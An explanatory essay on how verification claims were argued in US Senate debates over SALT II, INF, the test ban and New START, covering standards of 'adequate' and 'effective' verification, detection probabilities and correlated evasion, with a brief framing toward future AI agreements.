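# Disputed estimates of treaty cheating: verification claims in US ratification debates and their lessons for AI agreements

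## What is a senator asked to believe when a treaty is called verifiable?

Arms control verification means finding out whether the parties to a treaty keep its terms, and deciding whether the answer is reliable enough to stake a country's security on. When a US president sends a treaty to the Senate, supporters tell senators that the country would catch any serious cheating in time to respond, and opponents say it would not. Both sides quote experts, who often use data from the same satellites, radars and seismometers. Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence now raise the same dispute, though no such agreement has yet reached the Senate.

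The argument became public during debates over three treaties. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 to cap their long-range nuclear forces, never came to a vote in the full Senate and never entered into force. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, received the Senate's consent in 1988 and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, in October 1999, and the United States has not ratified it since.

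### Two thirds of the senators present

Under the Constitution a president may make a treaty only if "two thirds of the Senators present concur". The rule had a precedent in the Continental Congress, where a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*. As the lawyer Arthur Rynearson explained in a Senate oral history, the Senate gives or withholds consent, and the president, not the Senate, may then ratify the treaty.

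If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes to pass, so 34 senators can block it. A treaty can also stall without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) notes that the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act, in which case the treaty stays before the committee from one Congress to the next. Reservations and amendments need only a simple majority, so a group of senators too small to approve a treaty can still attach conditions to it.

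Thirty-four senators can block a treaty because they doubt that the United States would catch a violation, even if they cannot show that the violation would succeed. In 1999, Senator John Warner said of the test ban that the case "should be beyond any reasonable doubt". He was speaking about whether American warheads would stay reliable without tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) records, but a senator can apply the same standard to detection, and no monitoring system could meet it.

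### Monitoring, compliance and verification

Calling a treaty verifiable combines three judgements, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a US listening post picks up the radio signals (telemetry) that a Soviet missile sends to the ground during a test flight, and the signals are in code.

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what a treaty party does, which includes picking up the signals and recognising the code. Engineers can usually settle monitoring questions, or at least say how unsure they are.

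A recording alone cannot settle whether the code breaks the treaty, which is a question of compliance. SALT II forbade each side to hide telemetry when doing so would impede verification. But the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) points out that the text never specified which data verification required, so the country running the test decided for itself what to encode. Two lawyers with perfect recordings could therefore disagree about whether it had complied. The State Department's compliance reports grade such doubt, and an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) gives "likely violation" and "highly probable violation" as typical findings. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) found that whether the two governments could resolve such cases often depended more on politics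 than on technique.

Verification includes both of these and a judgement about security, in this case whether the Soviet Union could use the hidden data to build a missile that changed the military balance before the United States noticed and responded. Usage varies, however. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "verification" for the political judgement on whether a party complies, while the Congressional Research Service, writing on the test ban, uses it for the question of whether monitoring is adequate to maintain security. Because the word is ambiguous, a speaker can move from "our sensors are good" to "the treaty is safe" without saying so.

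Deciding how much monitoring is enough requires a view of the stakes. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, illustrates this with a frozen river that two countries have agreed not to cross. How thin the ice must be to keep a country on its own side depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank. An engineer can measure the ice, but the rest is a guess about what the other country wants and fears. People who disagree about Soviet motives will therefore disagree about how much monitoring is enough, even if they accept the same measurements.

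Support for a treaty has not always depended on whether it could be verified. The Senate consented to the Biological Weapons Convention even though, according to The Foreign Service Journal, negotiators had rated its verifiability as low throughout. The George W. Bush administration put no verification provisions into its 2002 arms treaty with Russia because it thought neither side had a reason to cheat. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics in the 1970s and 1980s argued that even close monitoring could not justify a treaty with the Soviet Union, because the United States would lack the means or the will to respond to what it found.

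The Senate votes before a treaty takes effect, so there are no violations of it to find yet. Senators instead hear a forecast that specific instruments would probably detect a specific form and scale of cheating if the other side tried it.

Verification relies on two methods, national technical means and on-site inspection. "National technical means" is the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars, listening posts and other sensors, which mostly work from outside the other country. The United States and the Soviet Union would have run these even without a treaty. On-site inspection sends foreign or international inspectors into the monitored state, so the treaty has to grant them the right to enter. SALT II relied on national technical means. The INF Treaty was the first to add extensive inspections and data exchanges on US and Soviet territory.

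Inspections may reassure a doubtful senator more than they should. Inspectors see only the places a treaty opens to them, and only when it opens them. The Foreign Service Journal's article argues that only satellites and other remote intelligence offer any hope of detecting cheating at other places and times, and that an inspection scheme with almost no chance of finding anything can do harm by persuading people that someone has dealt with the problem. It calls this "feel-good verification". Inspection is also reciprocal. In the 2010 debate on the New START treaty with Russia, some critics thought the monitoring provisions gave the United States too little information, and others thought they gave Russia too much.

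### How to read a detection figure

Suppose a hallway smoke alarm sounds within two minutes for 95 of every 100 burning wastebaskets and 50 of every 100 smouldering cigarettes. Those percentages are *detection probabilities*, the chance that the alarm detects a stated event within a stated time. The *confidence level* is the degree of certainty someone demands before saying the alarm works. The *detection threshold* is the smallest fire the alarm detects at that level. A buyer who insists on 95 percent will say the threshold is a burning wastebasket, while a buyer content with 50 percent will say it is a smouldering cigarette. Both statements are true of the same alarm. If the alarm sounds for burnt toast, that is a *false alarm*. The owner can prevent it by turning down the sensitivity, but this raises the detection threshold.

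A complete claim about detection therefore has several parts, and politicians tend to leave out most of them, while nuclear inspectors have had to be more careful. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons, ties a required detection probability to a stated amount of material and a stated period. For plutonium, the amount is 8 kilograms. The period depends on how fast a state could turn the material into weapon components. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so a check that is timely for the uranium could be far too slow for the plutonium. The agency's glossary gives an example of an inspection that verifies fresh fuel with a 50 percent probability of detecting gross defects. A senator might find that figure alarming, but one inspection is only part of the system.

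In test-ban monitoring, detecting an event is easier than identifying it. The *Executive Summary* of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report describes a seismic station in Norway that recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton (equivalent to 250 tons of TNT) from 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about thirty times the background noise, so the station could have detected much smaller blasts. But earthquakes, collapsing mines and quarry explosions also shake the ground. Analysts could dismiss over 90 percent of Soviet seismic events as earthquakes because they were too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible place. For the rest, they compared the types of seismic wave, since an explosion pushes outward on all sides while an earthquake comes from two blocks of rock slipping past each other. Quarry blasts were harder to tell apart from nuclear tests because they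 produce similar signals.

One network has more than one threshold. The summary put detection, for a hypothetical network entirely outside the Soviet Union, below one kiloton, and identification at about one kiloton if nobody tried to fool the network. A tester who muffled the blast in a large cavity, or hid it behind an earthquake or a mining explosion, would raise the threshold further. An advocate who cites the first number and an opponent who cites the last are describing the same network. Their numbers differ mostly because of the evasion scenario, meaning the assumed method, size and duration of the cheating. Seismologists can only partly determine which scenarios are realistic. The rest is a judgement about how much trouble and risk the other government would accept.

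### Who supplies the estimates

The law requires the State Department to write a formal assessment of verification, which accompanies a treaty to the Senate. The intelligence agencies usually produce a separate assessment of monitoring at the Senate's request. In 1979 and 1988 an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still existed and did much of the verification work that the State Department does now. It also helped negotiate the treaties that it defended as verifiable.

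The CIA has generally been the leading voice on monitoring. An August 1979 letter in its files, addressed to the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, mentions its writer's recent testimony on how well the intelligence agencies could monitor SALT II. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, makes its own estimates, which sometimes differ from the CIA's. The nuclear weapons laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos and Livermore, know the most about how a state might conceal a test, but they also design the weapons that a test ban would stop them from testing. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says the laboratories have a strong vested interest in continued testing. It adds that this need not involve dishonesty, since every estimate has a margin of error and an institution's interests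 can influence which end of that margin its analysts prefer.

Scientists outside government offer a partial check on official claims about verification. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined test-ban monitoring in *CTBT Monitoring Capability*. Such bodies are only partly independent, because few people understand the subject without having worked on it for the government. The advisory panel for the 1988 seismic study included university seismologists, but also a former CIA director, William Colby, and staff from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories.

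Finally, the Senate's own committees review all of this and sometimes publish their views. The main example from the SALT II debate is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979).

### What secrecy does to the argument

Governments use the same equipment to monitor treaties and to spy on adversaries. SIPRI's chapter notes that one agency can use a picture as evidence of compliance while another uses it to aim missiles. Most of the evidence stays classified because a photograph good enough to prove a violation also reveals how good the camera is, which shows the other government what it needs to hide from view.

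Some of it is published later, with parts removed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) contains testimony that the committee heard in secret in November 1977 and published, "sanitized", the following May. The committee held a hearing on Soviet compliance with the earlier SALT agreements on 25 September 1979 and received a declassified transcript only three weeks later (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1979). The Intelligence Committee's findings on monitoring SALT II fill seven pages in the copy released by the CIA.

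Seven pages leave a lot of room for interpretation. On 5 October 1979 the White House said in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) that the findings supported the administration's view of SALT II as "adequately verifiable". A month earlier Senator Jake Garn, a Republican member of the same committee, had disputed the official account in *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979). A newspaper reader had no way to decide between them, because both could claim to rest on files that the reader would never see.

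*Politics of verification*, a 1980s article in *World Policy Journal*, argued that both camps exaggerated. Supporters of arms control boasted that American satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents compiled long lists of violations and frightening scenarios of worse ones. The article concluded that secrecy made verification a convenient tool for manipulating public opinion. That seems fair for missile treaties, where the best evidence came from satellites and intercepted signals. It fits the test ban less well, because seismology is a public science and university seismologists could check a good part of the government's case themselves. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites and make the data openly available.

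But openness did not produce agreement, even among informed people judging the same monitoring system. In its 2008 review of the test-ban debate, the Congressional Research Service reported that supporters said an evader would struggle to test unnoticed, and that any test small enough to escape detection would not affect the strategic balance. Opponents saw many opportunities for evasion and thought hidden tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

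## What counts as effective verification, and how does the standard decide the detection figure?

Supporters of the test ban asked whether the United States would catch cheating that changed the military balance, while some opponents asked whether it would catch cheating at all. Administrations of both parties have used the supporters' standard since the Nixon years. They called it "adequate" verification until 1981 and "effective" verification afterwards, but it is not clear that the standard itself changed.

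### From "adequate" to "effective"

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation at the SALT talks. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law that governed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Allan Krass's 1985 SIPRI book on verification, the House had proposed "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought the word less ambiguous.

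Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was considered adequately verifiable if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, used this standard to argue for SALT II when he testified in 1979. He said the Soviet Union faced a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily, and so would hardly justify the political risk, while anything large enough to matter would be detected in time for the United States to act.

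Brown's argument works only if the United States can detect the smallest violation that matters. If some violations are large enough to matter but small enough to hide, the Soviet Union can choose one of those. A senator could therefore accept everything Brown said about American satellites and still reject his conclusion if he or she thought smaller violations mattered.

The Reagan administration dropped "adequate" and revived "effective", the word the Senate had turned down. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) called "effective" the more stringent test and said it emphasized on-site inspection. Dewey also attacked the reasoning behind the double bind. Officials in the 1970s had assumed that the possibility of detection would deter cheating and that any secret gains would be trivial. He thought two Soviet projects had disproved both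 assumptions: the SS-25 missile, which he counted as a violation of SALT II, and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, set two principles for the new standard. Negotiators would first choose limits that mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them, instead of limiting only what satellites could already see. The verification measures would still have to detect real threats in time, but they would also have to "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing".

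Paul Nitze, who had led the US delegation when the INF talks began, gave the definition of effective verification that later officials repeated. In a speech on 15 December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, he said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not moved beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, and to detect such a move in time to respond. This was what Reagan meant by effective verification. A copy of the speech accompanies the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Hafemeister, who worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the early 1990s, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that Nitze added at the INF hearings that the response should "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

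Nitze acknowledged in his speech that the Soviet Union could hide a missile somewhere on its territory. He said that only a right to inspect anywhere at any time, without refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against this, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on American soil. He based his case on the claim that hidden missiles would lose their military value if the Soviet Union could not test them or train crews to use them.

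### Was "effective" any stricter?

Nitze's definition is nearly identical to the one from the 1970s. Both require that the United States be able to detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Krass, writing before the INF Treaty, called the switch "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" for breaking with earlier administrations. He did note one explanation that would have made the new test far harder. Under it, the United States needed a positive assessment that the other side was complying, and finding no important violations was not enough. But Nitze never claimed to have such an assessment for the INF Treaty, and his admission about the hidden missile rules it out.

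The criteria for "adequate" and "effective" verification also overlap. According to SIPRI's book, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed four factors that decide when verification is adequate: how friendly or hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. Paula DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, listed four factors for "effective" verification in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010): the other party's record of compliance, the risks of noncompliance, the difficulty of responding, and the limits a treaty would put on American freedom of action. Three of her four factors match the agency's, although she was using them to argue against a treaty.

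The amount of inspection the United States asked for did change. SALT II gave it no right to send inspectors, while the INF Treaty let it learn much more by allowing Americans to count missiles at Soviet bases, watch their destruction and monitor the output of a Soviet missile plant. But the word "effective" did not define how much inspection was enough. In August 1987, Dewey reported, the administration gave up its demand for short-notice inspections at all declared facilities and settled for a preselected handful. It also withdrew some of its demands for continuous monitoring. Four months later, Nitze described the outcome as effective verification.

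The standard tightened most clearly in 1992 with START, the treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's test to the Senate and added that verification should also allow the United States "to detect patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk (quoted in Hafemeister). A system could pass Nitze's test but fail Baker's if it caught a large secret force but missed a long run of small breaches. The Bush administration therefore changed the basic test, which the Reagan administration had kept while asking for more inspection.

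### How large is a militarily significant violation?

Both standards depend on the phrase "militarily significant", but there is no agreement on how large a violation must be to qualify. START II, a 1993 treaty, would have cut each side's deployed warheads further, to 3,500. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged the disagreement in *START II Treaty* (1995), where it recommended approving the treaty. William Perry, Clinton's defense secretary, had told the committee that a violation would need to add warheads "measured in the many hundreds" to have a chance of qualifying. The committee preferred a lower threshold, though it gave no number, and worried more about extra missiles and bombers than about extra warheads. Yet it also judged that American reserves would give acceptable interim protection against a breakout (a rapid expansion beyond the treaty's limits) of as many as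 2,500 warheads.

Even an agreed number can sound harmless or alarming depending on the units. SIPRI's book describes a proposal to ban the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. Its backers would have called the ban adequately verifiable if the United States had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production, over ten years, of more than a tenth of its own stockpile. That is one percent of the stockpile a year, which sounds too small to upset a military balance. But one percent is a tonne of plutonium, or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and Krass reckoned it could make at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown observed that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. It would take longer to explain that the other side would still have to build the weapons, find missiles or aircraft to carry them and fit them into its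 war plans, all in secret.

Krass argued that people choose a threshold according to what they think nuclear weapons are for. People who think the weapons serve only to deter attack, and that each side can already destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, can tolerate large shifts in numbers. Much smaller shifts will seem dangerous to anyone who thinks a modest lead gives a government leverage in a crisis. In SIPRI's concluding chapter, he wrote that arguments about verification very often stand in for this disagreement about doctrine. He therefore considered any standard of adequacy partly arbitrary and open to negotiation, though he still thought military significance was the only workable standard for a verification system.

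Krass thought that some questions about detection were matters of fact rather than opinion. Engineers can calculate the chance that a network of seismographs will pick up an explosion of a given size, using the strength of the signal, the background noise and the distance to each station. Whether that chance is adequate is, as he said, a political judgement. He suggested that a government that wants to be sure of catching a cheat might demand 90 percent, while one that only wants to deter cheating might settle for 30. But a detection estimate can still be wrong, because it is a factual claim once somebody has specified the violation, the method and the period.

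Officials have used the standard more readily to defend a treaty than to review one. In 1992 the Senate attached a condition to START that required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations of several treaties with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister counted eleven pages on violations in the March 1993 report and little more than one on the comparison. He complained that the whole assessment of the INF Treaty was a single sentence saying that on balance the treaty had strengthened Western security. He was not a neutral critic, since he had worked for the committee that wanted the comparison, but his page counts are hard to dismiss.

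### The case that every violation counts

Other critics, whom Krass called the "legalistic" school, thought that military significance was the wrong test. They mainly argued that a government that breaks small promises cannot be trusted with large ones, and that if the United States overlooks small violations, the other side will learn that it can try bigger ones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed part of this view in 1995 when it wrote that "all violations, intentional or otherwise, are significant". It reasoned that as both arsenals shrink, even minor noncompliance carries proportionately more risk.

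The argument about intent has some force, because a violation that adds nothing to an arsenal can still help an analyst predict the next one. But how much it helps depends on why the violation happened. The six INF violations listed in the 1993 report included two missiles left at a base after the Soviet Union should have removed them, and a ten-day refusal to let American equipment X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judged that none of the six was militarily significant and put most of them down to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. In *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, its 2010 report on New START, the U.S. Senate Foreign Relations Committee likewise thought that most breaches of START came from wanting to avoid the cost of complying. It suspected the same of the Krasnoyarsk radar, since a permitted site would have been more expensive. It treated the secret Soviet biological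 weapons programme as a different matter, and as a reminder of why verification was important.

Searching for every violation also raises more false alarms, because analysts have to examine more ambiguous events, and each accusation strains the treaty. Krass placed a "metaphysical" school at the far end of this approach. Its members wanted the Soviet Union to prove that it was not cheating, and their favourite saying was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." The saying is true whether or not the Soviets had hidden anything, so no inspection could provide evidence against it.

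One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband came home and said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that "in that case as in this", it would depend on the alternative. As SIPRI's book points out, the alternative in arms control was no agreement, and without one the Soviet Union could build openly what opponents feared it would build in secret. A treaty can still make a government complacent, but senators have to compare an imperfectly monitored treaty with the available alternatives, which don't include perfect monitoring. Opponents have often accepted that monitoring can't be perfect. DeSutter began her case against New START by saying that there is no perfect verification.

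### The dispute over New START

The 2010 debate shows how much the answer can depend on the part of Nitze's definition about responding to a violation. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Robert Gates, Obama's defense secretary, assured the Senate in a letter that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" because of the verification regime and the ability of American forces to survive an attack and strike back. Extra Russian warheads, he wrote, would have little or no effect on that ability, because American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. The United States could also put more warheads on its own missiles.

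The second reason makes the first much less important, because almost any monitoring system passes Nitze's test if almost no amount of cheating would matter. As director of central intelligence in 1992, Gates had testified that the agencies would have trouble counting Russian warheads and the mobile missiles that Russia kept in reserve. According to the U.S. Senate report, the same concerns still applied in 2010. The committee nonetheless judged New START "effectively verifiable", provided that the government gave a high priority to inspections and to its own satellites.

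The committee thought Nitze's definition left out the most valuable effect of verification, which is to deter the other side from cheating. Nitze's speech does mention deterrence in the sentence after the definition. The committee argued that Russia had little reason to cheat, since it could not afford a larger force and could legally build up its capacity to add warheads later.

Kit Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, disagreed. Smith (2020), who wrote the classified analysis behind Bond's case as a member of the committee's staff, set out that case in *Verification After the New START Treaty*. Bond argued that Russia had violated many earlier treaties, so this one needed stricter verification than usual. He also objected to how New START counted warheads. START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the United States could count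 missiles and multiply. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and a missile could carry any number. Inspectors could check ten missiles a year, or 2 to 3 percent of the force.

Bond's other two points were about breakout. The treaty allowed Russia to keep spare warheads that it could load quickly in a crisis, and it set no limit on mobile missiles in storage. According to Smith, the intelligence agencies thought Russia was unlikely to cheat on the warhead limit because it had this legal alternative. DeSutter sarcastically predicted very few violations, because the treaty forbade so little and gave the United States so little information with which to prove a breach.

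The committee thought that Russia's legal options made cheating less likely and the treaty easier to verify, while Bond and his allies thought that the same options made the treaty's limits less valuable. Both can be right. If they are, the dispute is about what the treaty should have limited, and less about detection than the word "verification" suggests.

The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, and the United States and Russia both met its February 2018 deadline for reductions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Smith accepted in 2020 that Russia appeared to have complied, but added that nobody could really know and that "we've never found anything successfully hidden".

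### Six blanks in one sentence

The claim "We would detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond" depends on six things left to the speaker: how large the violation is, how the other side hides it, how many times it cheats, how soon the United States finds out, how long the United States needs to respond, and how sure it has to be. Changing any one of them can change whether the claim holds, even with the same monitoring equipment.

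Warhead inspections are more likely to catch large violations than small ones. The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the ten inspections a year. Suppose a government with 400 missiles cheats by putting two extra warheads on some of them, and inspectors pick ten missiles at random each year. To hide 20 extra warheads, the government has to overload 10 missiles, and the inspectors have about a 22 percent chance of picking at least one of those in a year. To hide 200, it has to overload 100 missiles, and the chance rises to about 94 percent. This illustrates Brown's double bind. A senator who demands 90 percent confidence will call the inspections effective if significance starts at 200 warheads, and ineffective if it starts at 20. If the smaller scheme runs for ten years, the chance that inspectors pick an overloaded missile at some point grows to about 92 percent, though by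 then the extra warheads may have served their purpose.

This assumes that inspectors who find an overloaded missile can recognize it as evidence of cheating, which critics of New START doubted. DeSutter asked what it would prove to find six warheads on a missile when analysts had expected two, since the treaty allowed Russia to vary the number of warheads per missile. Smith argued that one mismatch could not show that the whole force had exceeded its limit, and that clean results could not show that it hadn't. He was right that neither would be proof, but the committee answered in the U.S. Senate report that repeated clean inspections make large-scale cheating less likely. This is mathematically correct as long as the inspectors' picks are unrelated to where the cheating is.

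That condition fails if Russia changes its method and keeps the overloaded missiles at sea or out on patrol whenever inspectors arrive. The inspectors' chance of finding one then falls to zero, whether there are 20 extra warheads or 200, and ten more years of inspections would not raise it. The committee considered this scenario and thought it impractical. Submarines and mobile launchers have to return for maintenance, crews need to train, and Russia had to stop moving missiles out of a base within an hour of inspectors naming it. Each missile also had a serial number, so after a few visits analysts would notice which ones were never there. These are good reasons to think the chance of detection is above zero, but they don't establish how large it is.

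### One hidden test or ten

The number of violations causes the most confusion, because two advocates can quote very different figures and both be correct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitoring network has a 30 percent chance of detecting one small hidden nuclear test. It has a 70 percent chance of missing it. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, the chance of missing all ten in a series is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.03. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore

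1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

If *p* is the chance of detecting one violation and *n* is the number of violations, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An opponent of the treaty can cite the 70 percent chance that a single test goes undetected, while a supporter can cite the 3 percent chance that a whole testing programme does. Each figure suits its speaker, but each also follows from a standard. Under Nitze's standard, the programme usually matters more, because a single small explosion may not be enough to develop a new warhead. The single test matters to someone who thinks that any violation reveals bad faith, or that one test would teach the other side something valuable. On these numbers, a senator who demands 90 percent confidence of detecting a violation would find the network inadequate if the other side tested once but adequate if it tested seven times.

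Response time can lower the figure again. Suppose the other side tests once a year and has a usable weapon after the fifth test, and the United States needs two years to respond. The United States then has to detect at least one of the first three tests, and its chance of doing so is about 66 percent. Its chance of detecting at least one of ten tests is still 97 percent, but a first detection after the third test would come too late.

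All these figures assume that the network's chance of detecting one test is independent of whether it detects the others, and a senator should question that assumption first. A government that hides ten tests will probably hide them all in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that its method defeats the network every time, and that otherwise the network detects each test with probability 0.6. The chance of detecting any single test is still 0.30, but the chance of detecting at least one of ten falls from 0.97 to just under one half. More tests can't raise it above one half, because if the method works, the network detects none of them.

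| Number of hidden tests | Chance of detecting at least one, if tests are independent | Chance of detecting at least one, if all share one method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Both columns start with the same expert estimate of 30 percent for a single test. Two seismologists could give the Senate identical testimony about one explosion but disagree widely about ten, and a senator couldn't tell from the 30 percent which of them to believe. They would disagree because they attribute the uncertainty to different sources. In the first column it comes from luck, such as the background noise on the day, which evens out over a series of tests. In the second it comes from not knowing whether the hiding place works, so more tests at the same place don't even it out.

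The shared method also changes the cheat's incentives. Independent tests each carry the same 30 percent risk of detection. If the tests share a method, a government that hears nothing after the first has reason to think the method may well work, and on these numbers the risk for the second test falls to about 17 percent. After three tests with no response, the risk for the fourth is below 4 percent. The cheat cannot be certain, because the United States may have noticed and kept quiet to protect its sources. Still, the supporters' claim that a long programme is more dangerous than a short one is much weaker for a government that has already got away with the first few tests.

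The Krasnoyarsk radar is an example of detection failures with a common cause. Dewey wrote that it went unnoticed for about eighteen months because US intelligence did not know to look for it and concentrated its resources on a few places it considered important. More satellite passes over those places would not have found the radar any sooner. Anyone who had calculated a chance of detection per pass, and multiplied the chances of a miss as if the passes were independent, would have been badly overconfident.

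The assumption of independence is easier to defend when a violation has several steps and each needs its own kind of concealment. In 1995 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered whether Russia could secretly put banned heavy missiles back into silos that it had converted for smaller ones. Russia would have to undo or fake the silo conversion, keep a hidden stock of the missiles, and then move, install and fuel them. If each of these three stages had a 70 percent chance of going unnoticed (another invented figure), the whole scheme would have a 34 percent chance. Multiplying is more reasonable here than for ten tests in the same kind of cavity, since a trick that fools a satellite looking at a silo does little to hide a warehouse of missiles. But independence is still an assumption, because analysts who had stopped paying attention to Russian missile forces could have missed every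 stage. That February, a CIA official had told the committee about a steady loss of trained analysts in that field.

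## What did each side claim about monitoring SALT II, and on what evidence?

SALT II capped each side's heavy bombers and long-range missile launchers at a combined 2,250, effective by 1982, and restricted how each side could change its missiles. US officials were confident they could monitor the cap. Much of the public argument in 1979 was about the restrictions on missile changes.

Launchers are easy to count, which is partly why the treaty limited them. Sidney Graybeal had been a US commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments took complaints about compliance. He recalled in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners first considered limiting missiles but switched to launchers around 1966 because US sensors could monitor them more easily. A missile can be kept in a shed, but a silo is a large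 hole in the ground and a submarine is built in a known shipyard. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, writing in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), thought satellites were best suited to this kind of counting.

Missile characteristics were harder to monitor because analysts had to work them out from test flights. The treaty allowed each side to introduce only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). If either side changed a key characteristic of an existing missile by more than 5 percent, up or down, the missile counted as new. The treaty also limited cruise missiles launched from the ground or the sea to a range of 600 kilometres. Garn attacked this limit as lopsided because so much of the Soviet Union lies far from the coast. The range of a cruise missile is difficult for outside observers to judge, since one that flies 600 kilometres in a test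 may have enough fuel to go further.

### The listening posts in Iran

Much of the data on Soviet missiles had come from two CIA listening posts in Iran, close to the Soviet border. Together with satellites, the posts monitored most Soviet missile tests, and analysts could use the results to work out a missile's length, diameter and launch weight, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). Some of the data came from telemetry, such as readings of fuel flow, which are one way to calculate a missile's weight and how heavy a payload it can carry. The Iranian revolution shut both posts in early 1979, a few months before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty.

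In April newspapers obtained a CIA estimate that it would take up to five years to make up fully for the loss. Harold Brown confirmed the estimate but said the United States might within a year have facilities adequate to foil any big Soviet cheating, Reuters reported in The Press' *Doubt over S.A.L.T* (1979). The two figures are compatible, because Brown was not estimating when the United States would recover everything it had lost. In Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979), a presidential aide said of the replacement plan, "It doesn't get it all back, but it's sufficient."

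Garn said that nothing could replace the posts before 1984, which matches the CIA's estimate of five years from 1979. The treaty was due to expire in 1985. He called official talk of substitutes "a lie" and concluded that the United States could not verify SALT II and would not be able to for years. But the CIA's estimate was for full recovery, so it could not support that conclusion alone. Garn also had to show that monitoring the treaty required whatever capability was still missing after one year, and Brown had to show that it did not.

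Garn did offer technical reasons for doubting one of the substitutes the administration was considering, U-2 spy planes. He said that a U-2 could not carry a big enough antenna or the necessary equipment and crew. He also doubted that the planes would be in the air at the right moment, since the Soviet Union did not announce its tests. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected to another option, telling an audience that the Caucasus mountains would block new listening posts in Turkey from receiving signals from the crucial early part of a flight.

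At a mock Senate hearing in Ohio in June 1979, which Senator John Glenn attended, Milburn and Watman argued that losing the US monitoring stations in Iran mattered less than it seemed. Their main reason was that verifying a treaty requires less precision than military intelligence does. A war planner wants to know how accurate a Soviet missile is, for instance, but SALT II did not limit accuracy, so monitoring the treaty did not require that information.

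The general point is sound, but it applies less well to the Iranian posts than they hoped. Brown himself had said in April that much of the information from Iran was "connected with features that will be limited" by SALT II, so much of what the CIA had lost would have been useful for monitoring the treaty.

Senator Gordon Humphrey gave the most precise version of the critics' case in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980). American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent, and he asked how anyone could verify a 5 percent change from such an uncertain baseline.

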